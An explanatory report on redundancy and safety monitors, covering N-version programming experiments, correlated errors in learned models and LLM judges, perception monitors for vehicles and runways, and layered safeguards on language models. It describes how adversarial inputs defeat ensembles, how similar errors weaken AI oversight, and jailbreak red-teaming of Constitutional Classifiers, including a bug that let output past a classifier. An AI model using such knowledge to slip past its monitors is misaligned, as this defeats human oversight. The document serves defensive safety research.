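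Voting avoids the handover to a weaker controller, because the remaining channels outvote a faulty one and the service continues. It works well when correct channels produce nearly the same output, but learned drivers may disagree even when each is correct. One may steer left round a van and another right, and the average of the two would hit it. The voter could instead compare which obstacles the channels have detected, or test each plan for safety, though a voter that tests plans has become a checker. Every channel also has to be complex enough to drive, so designers cannot claim that any of them is simple enough to be free of faults.

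The Boeing 777 combines the two approaches. According to Sha, it uses triple-triple redundancy to protect against hardware failures and relies on the differences between its new control software and the older 747-based control laws to protect against software errors.

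## Experiments on diversity in software and machine-learning models

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Early advocates expected the versions to fail independently, which experimenters can check by running many versions on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test this expectation.

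### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set might have removed the same common faults from all of them.

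Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each run's 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

Two or more of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence for these programs.

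The common faults found in a first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared schooling does not explain the result. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times as a result and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. This fits the idea that some demands are hard for almost everyone.

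### How much diversity still helped

The published failure counts are detailed enough to calculate how often an average pair or trio of these programs would fail.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs | Failures per million if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, when both fail | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three programs, when at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |

Adding a second program therefore reduced failures about 54-fold, provided that one correct output was enough to keep the system safe. If the two programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 1,900-fold. The 54-fold reduction corresponds to a β of about 2%, well below the 12 to 20% that Hauge and colleagues suggested for valves and detectors.

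Two programs cannot form a majority, so the system needs a rule for when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two systems of the time that compared a pair of programs. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnected if the outputs differed too much for too long, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. In the experiment, an average pair would disagree on about 1,380 inputs per million, because an error by either program causes a disagreement. Comparing outputs would reduce undetected errors from 702 per million to at most 13, but it would interrupt the service about twice as often as a single program errs. The experiment did not count missed launches and needless launches separately, since it treated any wrong output value as a failure.

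### What an average hides about a particular pair

Particular pairs differed enormously from the average. Each pair in the table has one program from each university.

| Pair of programs | Failures of each per million | Joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
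| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it would be useless as a backup for program 8. Program 24 would have been a perfect backup for program 3 in these tests. An assessor could not have told from how the students worked which kind of pair a project had. Littlewood and Rushby likewise conclude that the experiment shows considerable benefits from diversity on average but does not help to assess a particular system.

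Testing two programs together helps only if they fail together often enough to observe. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a million tests would probably show no joint failure. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

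### The dispute over the 1986 result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process at UCLA had produced six programs with hardly any identical faults.

After nearly five years, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They mainly objected that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns failures on the same input. In their own data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs often made both fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. As for quality, their programs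 failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

The best evidence in the dispute came from a NASA-led project reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. The programs again did not fail independently, but according to Knight and Leveson, a single program failed on 0.6% of inputs on average and a majority vote among three failed on 0.02%, a 30-fold reduction.

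This settled the narrow question in Knight and Leveson's favour, but not whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures, because nobody had compared two processes on the same task. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than the dispute suggests. They had studied one short program written by students, and they advised against relying on N-version programming for extremely high reliability but did not claim that it never works.

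### Programs from an online competition

For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen used more than 2.5 million programs submitted from around the world to a programming competition with over 1,500 tasks. He studied programs in pairs, counting a pair as failed only when both programs failed. For reliable programs, adding the second program reduced failures by a factor of about 100 on average.

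Unreliable programs failed almost independently, and dependence grew as the programs improved. If the average program fails on 1 input in 10,000, a 100-fold gain is far less than the 10,000-fold gain that independence would imply. In one simple task, the dependence arose because a few bugs largely determined which inputs were difficult. The 8,069 incorrect first attempts had 1,012 different sets of failing inputs, but only a few of these sets were common.

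Writing the two programs in different languages added little benefit. The only striking difference among C, C++ and Pascal was that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in counting loops, while C and C++ programmers made many. Most misunderstandings of a task apparently do not depend on the language.

Van der Meulen also tested simple run-time checks, which reject outputs that are implausible or inconsistent. These checks resemble the shuttle's obstacle checker more than a second complete program does. They prevented fewer failures than a second program did, and the benefit varied widely because a check helps only if it matches the faults the programmer made. However, they helped reliable programs as much as unreliable ones, so they should stay in a program even when it seems finished. The competition programs were very short, and larger systems may behave differently.

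### The 1986 task given to coding agents

Language models have made additional versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each made one attempt. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

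Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess was smaller than in 1986, but the failures were more concentrated. The reported counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Most of these programs contained the same geometric error. To test whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points lie almost in a line.

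This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models, so changing the language again added little diversity. The choice of agent did matter, but mainly because some agents solved the problem correctly. For example, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed.

A majority vote among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, the threefold gain is much smaller than the 19-fold gain in 1986, and more than half of the 387 comes from the single worst program, which the others almost always outvoted. On the 419 shared inputs, a randomly chosen program fails about 37% of the time and a majority of three about 31% of the time. Voting therefore protected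 well against one unusually bad program but hardly at all against a misconception that many models shared.

### Making learned models err on different inputs

A designer can make two learned models differ in their random starting weights, architecture, training data or training task. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared image classifiers that differed in several of these ways. The more their training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were. Accurate models trained in the usual way, on images with fixed labels, tended to make similar predictions even when other details varied.

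In one example of a good combination, two models were each right on about 76.5% of images, and together they reached 83.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 5.5% of images. The combined model was wrong on 16.6%, but this isn't the rate at which both models were wrong, because the combination can also give the wrong answer when one of them is right. A monitor that only has to detect disagreement between the models could catch some of those cases, but it would intervene more often.

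A different type of sensor is a more obvious source of diversity, but it still needs testing. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental golf cart that used cameras and a learned object detector. Its safety monitor had a laser scanner, partly to cover the cameras' blind spot. In laboratory tests, the laser sometimes missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance poorly, a problem that had not appeared in simulation. The tests give no failure rates, but they show that two sensors that work on different principles can still share a blind spot.

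Attackers can also make errors coincide. An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an alteration designed for one network could also fool another trained on different examples. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on their own model and use it against one whose internals are secret.

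*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why one attack can work against several models. Images contain patterns that help predict the label, but people do not notice them and small changes can destroy them. Because these patterns are useful for the task, separately trained models tend to learn the same ones, and an attack on a pattern works against every model that relies on it.

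Combining models does not necessarily remove this weakness. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, and found that an attacker who knew about the whole combination could still defeat each of them with small changes to the input. Unlike ordinary testing, an attack involves searching for weaknesses that two layers share, so the joint failure rate on ordinary inputs does not put a limit on the rate under attack, for image classifiers or for safeguards on language models.

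### Language models that check other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

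A checker that compares its own answer with the primary model's catches fewer errors when the two tend to give the same wrong answers. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions with four options. If they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, the checker accepts a wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions. If instead the checker is wrong on half of the questions the primary gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it accepts a wrong answer on 3% of questions, about nine times as many. Each model is still wrong on 10% of questions, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

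The 60% figure covers only the second part of this effect, which is how often two models agree when both are wrong. To estimate the checker's pfd, a designer also needs to know how often both are wrong.

Many checkers grade an answer without producing their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The researchers also found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. A developer who replaces both the primary and its checker with better models may therefore gain less than the two accuracy figures suggest.

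### A monitor that misses more as the driver improves

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car to measure how a monitor's pfd changes as the driver improves. They saved a neural network at five stages as it learned to drive, then tested each saved version on the same 2,400 scenarios in city traffic of four levels of difficulty. Each run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

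They then replayed every trip with a conventional monitor that used a laser scanner and could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. Each trip that would have ended in a crash without the monitor counted as a demand on it, and the monitor missed the demand if the car still crashed. The table compares the second stage of training with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor's pfd | Crashes per km with monitor |
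|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

After further training, the driver alone was safer in all four conditions, but the car with its monitor crashed slightly more often than before. In normal traffic, the crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre, while those it missed stayed about the same. The training had mostly removed errors that the monitor would have caught anyway. In the earlier shuttle calculation, a better driver raised the checker's pfd but left the missed hazards unchanged. The simulation shows that missed hazards can also increase.

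The monitor still prevented crashes at every stage, and the car was safer at the fifth stage than at the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The simulated driver was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres, and all five stages came from a single training run. The smallest difference in the table, which was in normal traffic, could well be due to chance.

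The study also leaves out the monitor's effect on availability. The researchers recorded false alarms but did not let them brake the car. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1% of time steps, at ten steps a second. A rate of 0.6% works out to one false alarm every 17 seconds on average, although they probably came in clusters. In service, each alarm would have triggered emergency braking.

Averaged over the four conditions, the fifth-stage car with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who multiplied the new driver's crash rate by the monitor's pfd from the second stage would have predicted 0.107, an underestimate of 39%. Measuring the two factors separately takes far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole car, but multiplying them is valid only if the monitor's pfd stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues therefore conclude that developers have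 to assess the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver.

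## Experiments on monitors for machine-learned perception

Terrosi and colleagues measured how many crashes their monitor prevented, but not how much driving it would have interrupted. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed measures that cover both. A monitor's safety gain is the hazard it removes, and its residual hazard is what remains. Its availability cost is how much less of its task the system completes because of the monitor.

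### Three measures of a monitor

For any situation, Guerin and colleagues add up what happens after the perception model gives its answer. The safety return, S, is high if the system stays out of danger. The mission return, M, is high if the system makes progress with its task. The three measures are averages over the situations that the system meets in service:

- safety gain = average of S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
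- residual hazard = average of S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)
- availability cost = average of M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The first two add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system.

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a car in a city, because that would require a model of everything that might happen after each answer. Researchers therefore use a labelled test set and simplified returns. In the simplest version, S is 0 if a wrong answer gets past the monitor and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct answer and 1 otherwise. For n images, the measures become

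- safety gain = TP / n, where TP (true positives) is the number of wrong answers that the monitor rejects
- residual hazard = FN / n, where FN (false negatives) is the number of wrong answers that it accepts
- availability cost = FP / n, where FP (false positives) is the number of correct answers that it rejects

Suppose the shuttle's camera model misreads 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 150 of those and 80 of the other 800. The monitor's safety gain is 0.15, its residual hazard is 0.05 and its availability cost is 0.08. Its pfd is the residual hazard as a share of the total hazard, 0.05/0.20 or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 80/800 or 10%. These two shares are more useful for comparing monitors of different models, because the safety gain cannot exceed the model's error rate. As calculated here, the availability cost leaves out justified rejections, which also interrupt the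 service.

### What counts as a hazardous error

Guerin and colleagues tested one monitor on a simulated car and scored the monitor in two ways. In the simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in a zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if image contrast falls too low or if an object appears implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and sensor faults.

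| What the scoring counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions, and time the car stands still | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability under the first scoring, but under the second it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80%. A monitor can catch most of the bad frames and still miss the few that determine whether the car stops in time.

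The availability cost rises so much mainly because a stop ends the run. At 0.065 per frame, a run of 220 frames would have about 14 needless alarms, and the first one loses the rest of the run. The second scoring also counts the time lost to justified stops. A car that could restart after a needless stop would lose much less time, so the figure of 0.800 depends on the fallback as much as on the monitor.

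A needless rejection can also reduce safety. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone has to make an emergency landing in a city. A learned model proposes landing zones, and a monitor re-examines each one at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on whether it rejected unsafe zones, but about a third when scored on where the drone would finally land, because it sometimes rejected a good zone when there was no other.

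The definition of an error matters just as much for ordinary road images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compared several monitors for a detector of road users. One of them, a simple statistical classifier, rejected 39% of the images. If every missed object counted as an error, the monitor correctly rejected 18% of all images and wrongly rejected 21%. If only a missed car directly ahead counted, it correctly rejected 0.2% and wrongly rejected 39%.

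Salvi and colleagues designed their own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather, scene and image quality. It rejected only 3% of images, none of which contained a car directly ahead that the detector had missed. They say the monitor protected the vehicle with little loss of availability, and argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector did badly. But a safety gain of zero does not support the claim of protection. Only about a dozen of the test images seem to have contained such a miss, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good monitor from a useless one.

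### Three monitors for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Mathieu Dario and colleagues used the per-image measures. Their primary is a small neural network that looks for the runway in a picture taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that overlapped the true box too little. By this fairly strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

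The researchers put three monitors in series, two before the network and one after it:

1. The monitor for operating conditions checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the range specified for a normal landing approach. It uses position and attitude data and never examines the image.
2. The monitor for unusual inputs measures four properties of the image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of them falls at the extremes of the range seen in training.
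3. The monitor for unusual model behaviour records values from a late layer of the network. It rejects the answer if these values fall outside the ranges that accompanied correct detections in training.

The first three columns of figures are shares of all test images. The last two, calculated from them, are shares of the network's wrong and correct answers.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
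|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| Conditions and inputs | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| Inputs and behaviour | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 25% |
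| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did little better than chance. A monitor that rejected a random fifth of the images would catch a fifth of the errors and lose a fifth of the correct answers. The third did clearly better, rejecting wrong answers more than twice as often as correct ones.

The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The monitor for model behaviour alone rejected only 11% of the images and reduced the error rate to 18.1%. Adding the other two therefore barely lowers the error rate among accepted answers, although it leaves fewer wrong answers in total.

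The monitors' gains are nearly additive, with a sum of 12.7% for the separate monitors and 9.7% for all three together. The losses in availability are also nearly additive, with a sum of 37.5% and a combined loss of 31.1%. The combined figures are lower because an image counts only once, even if two monitors reject it. If the monitors' decisions were independent, together they would reject 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. They actually rejected 48% and 39%, so the three layers failed almost independently. But needless rejections accumulate in the same way, as they do in any chain where each monitor can intervene alone.

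Dario and colleagues take the near-additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This evidence is weak because a monitor that rejected images at random would also act independently of the others and add to their gains. Independence is valuable only between layers that each detect errors much better than chance. The researchers conclude that such monitors reduce availability too much for use in a safety-critical system.

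### Foggy, blurred and noisy images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The monitor for operating conditions could not detect the corruption, because the aircraft's position data stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, converted to shares of wrong and correct answers.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Unusual inputs: wrong / correct answers rejected | Unusual model behaviour: wrong / correct answers rejected |
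|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Fog, severe | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

The input monitor caught every error in the noisy images because it rejected nearly every noisy image, including the two thirds that the network had read correctly. Its safety gain there is high and its residual hazard is zero, but it did not distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. Fog also lies outside the specified operating conditions, which require clear daylight, so a strict operator might want the system to reject every foggy image anyway.

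Frosted blur is more worrying. It nearly doubled the network's error rate but hardly changed the four image properties, so both monitors rejected correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The monitor for model behaviour also did worse than chance on mildly noisy images. It relies on values from inside the network, and the corruption that causes the network's errors changes those values too.

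### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

These results reflect a more general difference between detecting an unfamiliar input and detecting an error. An image is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different kind of source than the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of unfamiliarity, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs, snow covering a familiar street, or a truck lying on its side. It also lists deliberate manipulation by an attacker and errors on ordinary images.

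A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can reduce availability by rejecting an unfamiliar image that the primary would have handled well, and it can leave a hazard by accepting a familiar image that the primary misreads.

To measure this gap, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving a monitor the true label, familiar or unfamiliar, of every image. They tested it with two networks as primaries, on ordinary test images mixed with images from 27 unfamiliar sets. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. When the images were distorted or came from an attacker, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

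In an example from the same study, one network classifies 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Given 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 63 errors on the ordinary ones and 196 on the brightened ones. Even a monitor that perfectly recognises brightened images would catch only the 196 errors on those images, miss the other 63, and reject 804 correct answers.

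Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. Accuracy falls steadily as the images get brighter, and no brightness level marks where an image stops being familiar. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, which anyone with a labelled test set can check. They also compared six existing monitors and found that their ranking at detecting unfamiliar inputs was a poor guide to their ranking at detecting errors, so a developer who chose a monitor by its published score for unfamiliar inputs might choose the wrong one.

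Judging monitors by whether they catch the primary's errors also suggests an easy improvement, which is to fit them only to training examples the primary gets right. Developers usually fit a monitor to all of the primary's training data, as examples of safe inputs. When Guérin and colleagues removed the examples the primary got wrong, one monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were justified barely changed. The runway monitor for model behaviour also leaves out such examples.

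An input's unfamiliarity may still matter where labelled errors are scarce. An operator can't collect examples of every condition the shuttle might meet, and a primary that happens to cope with one kind of strange image may fail on another. A cautious operator could therefore reject all unfamiliar inputs, provided that someone has measured how many correct answers this discards.

### Several frames and the driving context

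A single image contains limited evidence about whether the primary has erred, so some researchers have tried to use more. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a laser-based detector that can miss road users without giving any sign. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four frames, about 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has missed anything in the corridor ahead. The detector missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in that corridor in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

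The extra frames helped only a little. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the bad frames, the one-frame version raised false alarms on 82% of the good frames, and the four-frame version did so on 76%. The table shows the four-frame version's false alarm rates at other thresholds.

| Bad frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

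A monitor that raised alarms at random would give equal values in the two columns. At the 80% setting, more than three quarters of all alarms would be false. Yatbaz and colleagues call the work preliminary and offer the monitor as a low-overhead supporting signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism. They also tried using the detector's confidence score as an alarm and found it worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and more high scores.

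*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that uses more of the driving context. It reads messages from a simulated car's perception, prediction, planning and control software over several frames and predicts whether the car is about to collide, so it can ignore a missed object that does not affect the planned path. With false alarms limited to 5% of frames, it caught 38 percentage points more of the frames before a collision than the best competing monitor in one setting, and 30 points more in the other. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in the first setting and 2.8 seconds before it in the second, which in many situations is long enough to stop.

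The gain is much larger than that from extra frames alone, although the two studies used different systems and different definitions of an error. Cheng and colleagues also had their software search for simulated situations in which the current monitor was wrong, and retrained it on those. This improved detection of previously missed dangers more than the same amount of simulation aimed at random situations or at collisions in general. All of this took place in simulation, and false alarms on 5% of frames are still a lot. At ten frames a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds, though the alarms would come in clusters.

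The driving context can also help before any monitor has to act. The system in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the car's planning software to work out where an object would change the car's plan, and its detector examines those places more closely. In 465 simulated drives, the car braked hard unnecessarily less often with this system than with any of the alternatives, and missed the fewest occasions when it had to brake.

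There were 2 avoidable collisions in those drives and 5 to 8 for the alternatives, too few to distinguish the systems. *Check Your Blind Spots* presents the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

### From single images to whole journeys

Most of these figures are rates per image, so what they mean for a journey depends on how the system responds to a rejection. Suppose an aircraft takes 80 seconds to fly the last three nautical miles, and the runway network processes one image per second. The three monitors together would reject about 33 of the 80 images, 25 of them needlessly. If a single rejection made the crew break off the landing, hardly any aircraft would land.

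The system could instead wait for several rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, at least five in a row would occur on about 40% of approaches, and at least ten in a row on about 0.5%. But successive images are not independent, so long runs would be more common. Waiting for ten also means flying 700 metres without a runway position that the monitors accept.

The risk from missed objects also depends on whether the misses are independent. Salvi and colleagues assume tracking software that drops a car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash follows only after five more misses. If the detector missed a car in 20% of frames independently, the probability of nine misses in a row would be about 1 in 2 million. If the car's unusual shape made the detector miss it for a whole second, the tracker would lose it every time.

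Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous if the software handles it badly. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the returning vehicle as a new one and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A test that only counts missed frames would not distinguish such a gap from the same number of misses spread over a minute.

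*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers a compromise for researchers who cannot simulate the whole car. It measures a false detection by how much speed the car would lose needlessly, and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake once it detected the object. Both measures follow an object over time, so a persistent error counts more than a brief one.

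The composition of a test set also affects the results. About a fifth of the runway images lay outside the specified approach, probably far more than in normal landings. With fewer such images, the monitor for operating conditions would improve safety less and reduce availability less. In the pedestrian simulation, about 15% of the unmonitored runs ended in an accident. If accidents are much rarer in service, the base-rate effect makes needless interventions a larger share of all interventions.

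The runway monitors were also deliberately simple. To illustrate the principle, Dario and colleagues chose an input monitor that considers each image property separately. They had no weather data for the operating conditions. More elaborate monitors may well do better, so the 31% loss of availability is specific to these three monitors and these images.

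## Tests and production figures for language-model safeguards

Perception monitors mostly have to handle bad weather and awkward scenes, but safeguards on a language model must also withstand people trying to defeat them. The primary is the language model, and a demand arises when it would otherwise give dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The availability loss is a harmless request that the safeguards refuse, delay or pass to a weaker model. People who want dangerous help look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, so a measured miss rate depends on how hard the testers looked for them.

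### Layers around a deployed model

Developers first train the primary model to refuse dangerous requests. They can then add classifiers, separate models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the primary model's activations, the numbers the primary model computes internally while producing an answer.

| Layer | What it examines | What a false alarm costs the user |
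|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation, as part of the model's own work | A refusal |
| Input classifier | The request, before the model answers | A refusal or a weaker answer |
| Output classifier | The answer, while the model produces it | An answer that stops partway |
| Probe | The model's activations | A second check, and sometimes a refusal |
| Account-level review | A user's record of flagged requests | Restrictions on all later requests |

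When a layer raises an alarm, the service can refuse the request, hold it for a slower check, or reroute it to a less capable fallback model. Trained refusal is the least independent layer because it is part of the primary model, so a prompt that confuses the model may also disable the refusal.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier for Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates requests and answers of each kind, and the researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise these to make training data for the classifiers. After every token, or word fragment, the output classifier updates its estimate of how likely the answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate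 passes a threshold.

The study's best-known results come from two different versions of the system.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Attackers | About 183 active participants, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automated attacks |
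| Result | No jailbreak answered all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Under 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |

The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which makes it useless as a product, so the human attacks on it show what the design can do when nobody limits false alarms. The later version is practical, but it was tested only on automated attacks. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its 0.38-point increase in refusals corresponds to 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The improved method refused about 1.74% of real traffic when it covered the prototype's wider range of weapons.

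The participants came from outside the company and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, but Anthropic chose the questions and graded the answers. A software error made one report seem at first to contain a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all the questions in a field. The output classifier had flagged the response, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through before the response was stopped.

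Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers in place:

| Layers | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Trained refusal | 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal and both classifiers | 0.5% |

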